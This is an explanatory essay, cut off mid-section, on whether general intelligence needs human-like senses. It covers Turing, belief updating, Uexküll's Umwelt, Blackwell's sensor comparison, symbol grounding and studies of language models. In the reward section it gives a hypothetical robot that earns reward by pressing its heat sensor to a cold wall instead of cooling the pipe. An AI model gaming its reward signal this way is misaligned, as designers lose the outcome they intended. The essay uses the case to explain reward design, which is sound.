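# Artificial general intelligence with non-human senses and motivations

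## Senses, representations and motivation as parts of an agent's design

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can achieve goals or acquire skills across a wide range of situations, including new ones. This definition does not require human-like senses, concepts or motivations. Many pictures of AGI include them because people are the most familiar example of general intelligence. They give the system cameras for eyes, concepts that a person would recognise, and something like curiosity or hunger to motivate it. But a system could instead take in radio signals or source code, sort them by distinctions that no human language marks, and work towards goals that no person has. The questions of whether such a system could still be general, and how anyone would find out its goals, are nearly as old as the electronic computer.

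Alan Turing met a version of them in "Intelligent Machinery", a report that he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. One way to build a thinking machine, he supposed, was to replace a man part by part, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The result would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and even then it would have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, and far too slow. He preferred to try a "brain" almost without a body, and he named five fields for it to work in: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages, the most human item on the list, seemed to him to depend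 too much on sense organs and movement. (That guess has aged badly, since language models have learned languages from text.)

In the same report, Turing sketched how a machine could be motivated through two special input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine filled gaps in its table of instructions with provisional random entries. A pain signal erased these entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. The scheme does not depend on what else the machine can sense. Any signal on the pleasure line counts as pleasure, and a person decides when to send it.

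Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) raises the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Such a machine would fail his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Turing called the objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter for a machine that could play the game well. It remains important for machines that think well but imitate people poorly.

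### The agent loop

An agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and so affects what it observes next. At time $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which the agent never sees directly. What reaches it is an observation $o_t$, through its sensory channels (any routes by which information about the world gets in, including text and instrument readings). It then takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves on:

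$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The next state and the next observation depend, perhaps with some randomness, on the present state and the action. The agent has only its history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ to act on. Its policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulating software environments with language models, illustrates the difference between state and observation with the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may not change what appears on the screen.

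Because the state is hidden, it helps an agent to keep a belief $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$, a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action and observation the belief changes by Bayes' rule,

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s),$$

where $T$ is the chance that the action takes the world from $s$ to $s'$ and $O$ is the chance of the observation if the world is now in $s'$.

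For example, a small wheeled robot might work in a boiler room with a valve it can close and one pipe, which is hot or cold and painted black or white. The robot's only sensor reads heat and is right nine times in ten. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the pipe is hot. The sensor reads "hot", and the belief rises to 0.9. The robot then closes the valve, which cools a hot pipe four times in five and leaves a cold one cold, so the belief drops to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 before the next reading. The sensor reads "hot" again, and the belief rises to (0.18 × 0.9) / (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1), or about 0.66. The belief is lower than after the first "hot" reading because the calculation includes the effect of closing the valve.

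In this example, $O$ describes the robot's senses by specifying which states produce different readings, and how reliably. The representation is the internal state the agent uses to encode and distinguish things, here a single number that summarizes the whole history. A simpler robot that stored only its last reading would treat both "hot" readings alike. Few large agents keep an exact table of probabilities, and what they keep instead is often hard to interpret.

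A belief of 0.66 does not by itself give the agent a reason to try the valve again or to leave it alone. The design must also make some outcomes count as better for the agent than others. The usual device is a reward $r_t$, a number the agent receives at each step and is trained or built to accumulate as much of as it can. The total is often discounted, as in $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that earlier reward counts for more. Two robots with the same senses and beliefs will try to set the valve differently if one is rewarded for a cold pipe and the other for a hot one.

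Reward and goal can differ. The robot has no direct access to the pipe's state, so its builder cannot reward it for the cold pipe itself and may well reward it for "cold" readings instead. Pressing the sensor against a cold wall then earns as much reward as cooling the pipe. A goal here means an outcome or quantity that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not its designers intended it. By this definition, a robot that settles into pressing its sensor against the wall has cold readings as its goal. Reward also does not have to depend on a score from outside. A design could compute it from the robot's own states, for instance from how badly the robot predicted its last reading, which is called intrinsic motivation.

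### Different worlds in the same room

A second robot in the boiler room has a camera instead of a heat sensor. The pipe has four possible states (hot or cold, black or white). The first robot can only tell hot from cold and the second can only tell black from white, so they have no distinction in common even though they are in the same room.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it exists for a particular animal. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until a mammal passes. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) wrote that the tick picks out only butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, from everything around it. It drops when it smells the acid, and warmth then guides it. Uexküll held that what an animal perceives and what it can bring about form one closed unit, so a list of its senses would not be enough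 to describe its Umwelt.

Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, formalized this idea mathematically. Two states of the world are equivalent for an agent if, for every sequence of actions it might take, the readings that follow have the same probabilities. The agent's Umwelt is the set of distinctions between states that are not equivalent. Because the definition covers every sequence of actions, a new action can add a distinction without a new sensor. The heat-sensing robot cannot tell black paint from white, but with a lamp it could heat the pipe and sense how fast it warms, which is faster if the paint is black. For an agent that can act but senses nothing, all states are equivalent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) would still count a system with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy as a digital mind if it had no access to an external world. That may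 be right about minds, but such a system could not find out whether it was achieving anything outside itself.

Ay and Löhr show that an agent may be unable to discover some differences between states of its world. In their example, the world has five states and the agent only watches. If the world starts in one state, the agent sees a random 0 or 1 at every step, forever. If it starts in another, the agent sees one random digit, and then the world moves with equal chance to a state that always shows 0 or one that always shows 1, and from there to the first state. Both starting states look like a run of coin flips to the agent, though an engineer with the plans can see that they differ. Ay and Löhr also prove that, for compact worlds with continuous mechanisms, one can always swap the real mechanisms for others that use only the agent's own distinctions and produce exactly the same readings.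 An agent could therefore predict everything it will ever observe with a model that is wrong about the world, and a test of its predictions would not expose the error.

The definition sets an upper limit on the distinctions an agent could draw, and Ay and Löhr explicitly do not address how the agent's machinery would come to draw them. Two agents with the same camera could store quite different things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model's cognition follows distinctions unavailable to humans, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says artificial systems likely have some cognitive processes that people lack. Either could be true even of a system with the same sensors as a human.

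### Language models in the loop

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes text as *tokens*, which are common words and pieces of words, each with its own index number. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which recomputes them based on the tokens that came before. Researchers look for the model's representations in these intermediate numbers, which are called *activations*. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

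Training by prediction adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, the stored numbers that govern its computation, to lower the penalty $-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$ on the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training shapes the activations in whatever way improves the predictions, and nobody specifies what they should represent.

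Developers then usually train the model with reward. The model writes an answer or works through a task, and its score comes from a person's preference between two answers, a second network that imitates such preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In ordinary use, the model receives no reward and its weights do not change. Any motivation the model has at that point lies in the weights that training produced, and it cannot be reliably inferred from the scoring rule.

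Software makes the model an agent by passing it observations as text and carrying out the actions it writes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls such systems *language agents* and discusses a group of them that observe, reflect and plan. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language models live as beings in a two-dimensional grid world. At every step, each one receives a description of what is in view, messages from others nearby, its energy level, the time left in its life and its own notes from the previous step, and it returns an action and new notes. The agent's representations are therefore in its notes, which anyone can read, and in the model's activations, which take some work to interpret. The energy level resembles hunger, but it arrives as text like the other inputs, and whether a low level changes what the model does depends on its instructions and training.

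### Maps of possible minds

If senses, representations and motivation can all vary, one way to study the combinations is to map them, as the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. According to the summary in Yampolskiy (2014), *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman wanted to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by their inner workings. He expected sharp breaks in the space, and thought a single line between minds and everything else would be of little use. He later paired the space of designs with a space of requirements, and argued that comparing the two reveals trade-offs more often than it shows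 that one design is simply better. Sloman's research programme is a good way to think about a design, but it does not define axes or distances for the space.

The best-known picture of possible minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). All of humanity is a tiny dot in a huge region of possible minds, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person does from a petunia. Yudkowsky supports this by counting only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A claim about all of them has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. This is a reason to distrust sentences that begin "all minds" or "no mind".

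The advice is sound, but the number of possible minds supports it less than it seems to. The count is of descriptions, and a great many of the minds described could behave alike. Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds unintentionally illustrates this. He takes a mind with a favourite number, then repeatedly copies it and adds one to that number, which produces infinitely many minds that are almost identical. The count also doesn't show which designs people will build, and a few training methods and a shared stock of human text may keep those designs similar. Some general claims are also true by definition however many minds there are, such as the claim that no agent can respond to a difference that never affects it.

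*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes three maps of cognition, each with three axes. The first places systems without neurons, from bacteria to small robots made of living cells, by their spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second places animals, robots and software by computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. The third covers pairs of a human and an AI, but the paper defines one of its axes inconsistently, as the human's feedback control over the interaction in the text and as human cognitive complexity in the caption. Large parts of the maps are empty. On the second map, artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency. Solé and colleagues attribute the gap to how engineers design such systems, which can be off for a week and lose nothing, and whose objectives come from outside.

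Solé and colleagues define agency as $\left|\partial J / \partial \pi\right|$, the degree to which a system's own choices matter to its survival. Here $V$ measures how far the system is from breaking down for good, and $J(\pi)$ is the total $V$ it can expect over some period under policy $\pi$. If the boiler-room robot runs on mains power and nothing in the room can damage it, $V$ is the same whatever it does, so its agency is zero. It may still pursue cold readings with great skill. Low agency on this map is therefore no evidence that a system lacks goals, and the crowded corner should not be reassuring. Solé and colleagues also describe their spaces as non-metric, meaning that they place systems only relative to one another and the size of a gap on the map has no meaning.

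None of these maps has an axis for what a system can sense, which distinctions it draws, or what it works towards, so anyone judging a particular design has to assess these some other way. The first question is whether an agent with these senses, concepts and motivation could be generally intelligent at all. If it could, the second is how it compares with a human-like design. Yampolskiy finds existing intelligence tests heavily biased against non-human minds, and formal measures such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's are still disputed. The third question is what the agent is trying to do, since its reward, behaviour and activations may each support a different answer.

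## Whether general intelligence needs particular senses

Unfamiliar senses could keep an agent from being generally intelligent in two ways. First, its sensors might miss information that many goals depend on, and one can calculate whether they do. Second, thought itself might depend on having the right kind of senses, as many philosophers and AI researchers have argued. In that case, no amount of information from other senses would help.

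### Comparing two sensors

Suppose every object in a warehouse is red or blue, and also hot or cold. One agent has a camera that detects only colour, another has a thermometer, and both devices are perfectly accurate. If colour and heat are independent, so that half the red objects and half the blue ones are hot, the camera is useless for finding hot objects and the thermometer is useless for finding red ones.

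Now suppose that the two colours are equally common but nine in ten red objects are hot and nine in ten blue objects are cold. The agent with the camera can call every red object hot and every blue object cold, and it will be right nine times in ten. The information that the camera carries about heat is the uncertainty about heat before looking, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss,

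$$I(\text{colour};\text{heat}) = H(\text{heat}) - H(\text{heat} \mid \text{colour}) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53,$$

where the 0.47 comes from $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$. An agent can therefore pursue a goal about something it has no sensor for, as long as something it can sense goes along with it. This is also fragile. If somebody repaints the stock, the thermometer works as well as before, while the agent with the camera starts making mistakes and may see nothing unusual in its own readings.

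A sensor that provides fewer bits can still be more useful, depending on the agent's goal. Take a third agent whose only instrument is a strip of wax that melts on half of the hot objects and never on a cold one. The wax provides about 0.31 bits about heat, and an agent guessing from it is right three times in four, so it looks worse than the camera. Suppose, though, that the agent earns 1 point for every hot object it removes and loses 20 for every cold one. With the camera, removing a red object earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points on average, so the agent's best choice is to remove nothing and score zero. With the wax, it can remove the one object in four that melts the strip and earn a point each time.

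In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one sensor is at least as good as another for every goal. Let $P_A(a \mid s)$ be the probability that sensor $A$ gives reading $a$ when the world is in state $s$, and likewise for $B$. Then $A$ is at least as good as $B$ for every goal exactly when there is a fixed table of probabilities $M$ such that

$$P_B(b \mid s) = \sum_a M(b \mid a)\, P_A(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

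In words, someone who had only $A$'s readings could imitate $B$ by adding noise to them. One half of the theorem is easy to see, because an agent with $A$ could always add the noise and then do whatever an agent with $B$ would have done. The surprising half is that if no such table exists, there is some goal for which $B$ is strictly better. (A goal here means a payoff for each combination of state and action.)

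For any goal about heat alone, the camera is equivalent to a thermometer with one reading in ten flipped, so the thermometer is at least as good. When goals can also concern colour, neither instrument is at least as good as the other for every goal. The thermometer gives the same reading for a hot red object and a hot blue one, and adding noise to that reading cannot distinguish them.

For most pairs of real senses, each is better for some goals, because neither provides just a noisy version of the other's information. An eye and a radio receiver are one such pair. General intelligence requires success across a wide range of goals, not all of them, and I know of no theorem showing that only the human set of senses covers enough of them. An agent with a poor set of senses would still fail at many goals. To evaluate a proposed design, we should ask which goals depend on distinctions that its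 sensors miss and that it cannot infer from anything else it senses.

### Senses that no person has

Blackwell's theorem assumes an agent that makes full use of its readings, but learning to use an unfamiliar channel can be the hard part. For example, a person would find a photograph useless if its pixels were scrambled in a fixed order, even though it would carry as much information as the original.

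Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, tested how well controllers handle shuffled and noisy inputs in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The controller receives five numbers that describe the position and motion of the cart and pole. An ordinary network scored 593 on average over 1,000 trials, but only 38 when Tang and Ha shuffled the order of the numbers. Their own network scored 472 with the usual order and 471 with the shuffled one. When they added five channels of pure noise, their network scored 461, while an ordinary network with ten inputs scored 137.

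The network feeds each number $o_i$ to its own copy of the same small module. Each module sees only the history of its number and the agent's last action, and computes from these a list of numbers $k_i$, which works as a label for what the channel seems to be measuring. The network then combines the channels as

$$m_j = \sum_i \tanh\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) o_i,$$

where the lists $q_j$ are the same whatever the input and $d$ is their length. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling changes nothing. The last action matters because it helps a module tell from the way its number responds whether it is reading, say, the cart's speed or the pole's angle. This costs a few steps at the start of each trial, which is why the score is lower than 593. The experiment is modest by now, and the five quantities never changed, only their order. It does show that an agent can work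 out what its channels measure by acting, with nobody to label them.

Brains can do something similar, though slowly. Blind people have learned to see, in a limited way, using a device that presses a camera's image onto the skin of their backs, and Tang and Ha mention a grid of electrodes on the tongue that takes months to master. In an experiment published in 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur diverted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how this makes it possible to tell seeing from hearing. The experimenters trained each ferret to go one way for a light on its normal side and the other way for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they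 had learned for lights.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the animals used their auditory cortex to respond to light, since destroying it ruined that response while leaving their response to sound intact. But they deny that it had become a visual area. They argue that telling a light from a sound takes only a generic ability to detect a signal, which the auditory cortex may have had all along. This is a good objection to the popular reading of the experiment, that the cortex can become anything. It hardly matters for the question of artificial senses, because a piece of cortex that performs similar operations on whatever reaches it is, if anything, better evidence that much of perception does not depend on a particular sense organ.

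The most developed proposal for a sense that no animal has is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *codic cortex*, a sense for program code. A human programmer reads code line by line and soon loses track of how the lines relate to the whole. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes an AI that would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and would notice a missing safety check the way a person sees an edge. One way to build this sense would be to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and use the spread of results to represent what the line does. Yudkowsky did not count compilers or the chess computer Deep Blue as having such a sense, because a sense has to detect features and pass them to a larger system that forms concepts from them.

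Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that an AI does need senses but should probably start with ones quite unlike ours, such as a sense for billiard balls, for a large Go board or for code. His test for a code sense was whether it could recognise the same algorithm in two forms. For example, a program can compute the Fibonacci number $F(n)$ by calling itself to find $F(n-1)$ and $F(n-2)$ and adding the results, or it can keep a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ and repeatedly replace it with $(b, a+b)$. The two programs look almost nothing alike, but an AI with a sense for code should recognise them as the same thing, as we recognise a chess pawn when it is tilted. An agent that cared about speed would also need to sense how they differ, because for $n = 30$ the first makes about 2.7 million calls and the second takes about 30 steps.

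No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing, so a sense for code could only work on the kind of code found in practice. Yudkowsky expected this, and thought a sense that worked equally well on all possible code would probably be extracting the wrong features. Language models have since learned to write and repair programs from tokens, with no purpose-built sense for code. Yudkowsky's broader claim that early AI would do well to leave human senses aside looks more plausible than his expectation that programmers would have to design the replacements.

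### The argument that thought needs senses

None of this would satisfy someone who believes that thinking has to begin in perception. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the modern form of that view in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up every symbol but will find only more symbols. Harnad thought that some symbols must connect directly to the senses, and that others can then connect indirectly by being defined in terms of those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "horse with stripes".

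Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when an islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus, which has never seen a stick, can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and would fail a sensitive enough test.

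Bender and Koller's argument has done badly as a prediction about behaviour. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, having read far more text than would pass through one cable. But Bender and Koller also made a claim about meaning, which good answers do not refute. In his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. Behaviour is what matters for general intelligence, but the argument about meaning is still relevant if a lack of meaning would eventually cause failures in behaviour.

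Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces the argument that language models cannot think to two premises: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses. The first premise depends on what counts as a sense. If any input from the outside world counts, the premise is false, because language models clearly receive input. Someone could keep the premise by requiring a sense to involve rich experience or a picture-like form of representation, but would then have to explain why arithmetic, for example, should require either.

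Chalmers challenges the premise that thought requires senses by asking whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in empty space, with his sight veiled and his limbs apart, and thought he would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers starts with a simpler case, a system that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of all thought that requires sensing.

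Chalmers considers theories that might rule out a pure thinker, meaning a being that can think but has no senses. Some of these theories hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and others that thinking involves the body, tools or connections to the environment. Each has a weak version, which covers only some thought, and a strong version, which covers all of it. Only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers, and Chalmers finds the evidence for the strong versions thin. I think he is right, but this shows only that pure thinkers may be possible, not that one could develop. His pure thinker can think from the start, and he considers it very likely that a human born without any working sense would never develop the ability. A pure thinker would also be a poor candidate for general intelligence because, by Ay and Löhr's result, an agent without sensing cannot tell any states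 of the world apart.

Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker would miss quite a lot. It could not fully grasp the concepts *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could not point to an object in front of it and think "that". It could not think about Barack Obama in particular, only about whoever fits some description. Its idea of space might be purely mathematical. Its thoughts would mostly be about structure: logic, mathematics, causes, and hypotheses of the form "there are quantities related by such-and-such laws".

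Access to text gives a system without senses some of the thoughts it would otherwise lack. Chalmers argues that a system that reads about Obama can think about Obama, because its use of the name traces back through other speakers to him. Most people are connected to most of the things they talk about in the same way. Text still doesn't give the system the concept *red*, but it is less clear how much that matters for achieving goals. Chalmers uses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees red, she gains an experience, but if she is an ideal reasoner, it is hard to name a question she can answer only now. A reasoner with limited time might well answer some questions faster after having the experience.

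Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply to Harnad more directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system's history selected it for doing so. They think training on human feedback can provide such a history, because it rewards a model for describing the world correctly, and that cameras and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The weak point in this argument is that people who score answers reward what looks right to them, so training may have selected states for tracking the scorers' opinions instead of the world. Those states would still refer to something outside the text, though perhaps not to what the developers intended.

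The best reply on Harnad's side is that text carries human perception second-hand. People wrote about zebras after seeing them, so a language model's success does not show what an agent can do without senses. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares language to a shared codebook. Text contains the entries and the relations among them, while the content of each entry, such as the look of a zebra, is in the people who use it. Chalmers accepts that language models have an indirect sort of sensory grounding, and I think everyone has to. This means that an agent can do without human senses of its own if it has access to what people with those senses have written. Language models provide little evidence about an agent that has neither human senses nor such text.

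Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that text carries too little information, a case that does not rely on any theory of meaning. Observer reported from a conference in June 2026 that LeCun considers language models highly capable in areas such as coding but fundamentally limited, because data from cameras and other sensors is messier and harder to predict than language. His company is building systems that learn from such data. Xie and Alanwar give the arithmetic behind his argument. Language delivers under 12 bytes per second, while a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets.

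The ratio of fifty depends on which estimate of sensory input is used. Xie and Alanwar also cite an estimate of about $10^7$ bits per second for the output of a human retina. At that rate, two retinas would deliver about eight times as much data as the text over four years, with half the time awake. If one counts all sensory input, at their figure of $10^9$ bits per second, the ratio is about four hundred. The larger problem is that bytes, like bits, do not measure usefulness. Hours of video of a nursery wall contain a lot of data but are relevant to very few goals. By older estimates in the same review, vision also delivers about ten times as much data as touch and a hundred times as much as hearing. A child born blind therefore receives roughly a tenth of the usual amount, yet such children grow up generally intelligent. LeCun could fairly answer that they can still learn how the physical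 world behaves through touch and movement. So blindness is evidence that general intelligence does not need any one sense, but it leaves open whether an agent can do without all of them.

### What language conveys about appearance

Studies of people born blind can also test how much people learn about the visible world through language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked 20 people who were born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it probably has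 feathers, even if no one has said so. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions instead, the groups should have agreed most on colour, the property that sighted people found easiest to put into words.

"Second-hand" knowledge from language can therefore go beyond what people have said, because a good reasoner can draw new conclusions from it. An animal's shape can be inferred in this way, much as heat in the warehouse example can sometimes be inferred from an object's colour. An animal's colour is harder to infer because little else about the animal predicts it, so it resembles the cases where heat has no other sign.

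Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, looked for the same thing in language models. They trained models on text alone, then attached a *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers the language model can process alongside its tokens. They then gave the combined model a fairly small amount of training on images. They varied only the text, so they could see which kinds of text prepare a model for sight. Most of the models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 30 billion tokens.

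A small amount of text describing scenes and objects was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and scientific papers, kept improving the visual scores until it made up about three quarters of the mix. The gains were clearest on tasks such as counting objects or answering science questions about a diagram, and they followed almost the same curve with three different vision encoders. Skill at reading fine detail depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images, and no single specialised type of text consistently improved it.

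The effects are small, so the exact mix deserves little weight. In one search, the best mix (60% reasoning and 15% visual description) averaged 32.7 across 16 benchmarks and the worst averaged 30.7, and Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. In a larger run, with models of 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, a mix chosen to help vision scored 38.6, against 37.3 for one chosen to help language. When another model judged the explanations that accompanied answers, the share it rated logically sound rose from 4.5% with no code in the mix to 9.5% with only code, so more than nine in ten were still unsound. I take from the study that the ability to reason about what is in an image seems to carry over from text, while the ability to recognize what is there has to come from images.

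If text already supplies so much, adding images should make little difference on questions that a model can answer in words. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 models, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining how something looks, sounds, feels, tastes or smells. Across four pairs in which developers had built a vision-language model on top of a text-only one, training on images raised the score by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The best of the 30 models scored 69%, while a group of graduate students scored 86%.

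| | Visual questions | Sound, touch, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Both models in the table did better than people on questions about senses they had never had, such as touch, taste and smell, and much worse on questions about sight. This is partly because many of the visual questions ask for a rotation or a fold, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, while those about other senses ask about things people write about, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to draft the questions, which may have favoured it. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now, but the comparison within each pair is still informative. Adding pictures to the models' training did not supply what they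 lacked.

Xie and Alanwar's experiments with robot-control models suggest that an agent may not use every sense it has. They added a visual marker that identified the correct task in every frame of training, but the model never learned to use it because the written instructions already identified the task. In another test, a model followed its instructions in 97% of trials when nothing else in the scene indicated the task. But where the scene's layout had been enough to identify the task during training, the model never followed an instruction that conflicted with the layout. Training does not push a model to use a channel that adds no information to the others, even if that channel would later be the only reliable one. A list of an agent's sensors is therefore a poor guide to what it responds to, and evaluators have to put the channels in conflict and see which one the agent follows.

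### The record in Turing's five fields

Machines have long done well in games, language learning and translation, three of the five fields that Turing picked for his almost bodiless "brain". Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, and language models have learned to write and translate dozens of languages.

By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems from the written questions and set out its proofs in words. One of the five was a geometry problem. Chalmers treats geometry as a tricky case for pure thinkers because it may depend on spatial thinking, but these systems solved the problem without being given a diagram.

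Knight, Megyesi and Schaefer (2011) describe in *The Copiale Cipher* how they deciphered an eighteenth-century manuscript. They used software to group its symbols by which other symbols appeared near them, but they still had to make many of the guesses themselves. The text turned out to be in German and to describe the rituals of a secret society.

Robot control is more easily disrupted. When Xie and Alanwar tested a second robot-control model, π0.5, in scenes where the instruction conflicted with the familiar layout, it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials. In 42%, it completed neither that task nor the one the layout suggested.

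Turing's guess about where a mostly bodiless machine would do well has held up, but this doesn't show that these systems succeeded without senses. Current language models also take images as input, and they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of the mathematics their proofs build on. Reading an old cipher likewise depends on knowing how people write, since the hidden message is in a human language.

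Proofs and ciphers also suit an agent that works with text because the text usually contains the information needed to judge success, whether or not the agent has a body. Everything that decides whether a proof is correct is on the page, so for that goal text is as good a sensor as any in Blackwell's sense. A correct decipherment can usually be recognized because it produces readable sentences. By contrast, whether a walking robot is about to fall depends on forces and timings that a written description mostly leaves out. A design with unfamiliar senses should likewise be judged goal by goal. If its channels carried information about balance but not language, it could be excellent at walking and hopeless at ciphers.

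AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is still the clearest case of skill that doesn't depend on human perception, even indirectly. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. But it needed a separately trained network for each game.

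## Comparing internal representations across agents with different senses

Two agents can be equally good at a task but divide up the world differently, and two agents with different senses might still divide it up in much the same way. Behaviour often doesn't show which is the case, so researchers compare which items are alike and which are different in each agent's internal states. They can't compare the states number by number, because one network may hold 768 numbers for each item and another 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other.

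To compare the internal representations of two agents with different senses, researchers present the same items to both, each in a form that the agent can sense, such as photographs for one and captions for the other. They record the internal state each item produces. For each agent, they compute how similar its states are for every pair of items, which gives a table with a row and a column for each item, and then they compare the two tables. Neither agent has to sense the other's version of an item, but someone has to know which photograph goes with which caption.

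### Three measures and what they ignore

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of items in each agent's representations, then correlates the two agents' distances. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead of their values, so the score depends only on how closely the agents agree on the order of the pairs from most to least alike.

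*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the sizes as well. Subtract an agent's average state from each of its states, and let $\bar K(i,j)$ be the inner product of the results for items $i$ and $j$ (multiply matching numbers and add them up). For agents $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_A(i,j)\,\bar K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_B(i,j)^2}}.$$

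The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the overall scale of the states. The few directions in which the items differ most can dominate it.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* keeps much less. For each item $i$ it takes the set $N(i)$ of the $k$ items most like it, and averages the share of these neighbours that the two agents have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

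This ignores how far away the neighbours are and everything about items that are not neighbours.

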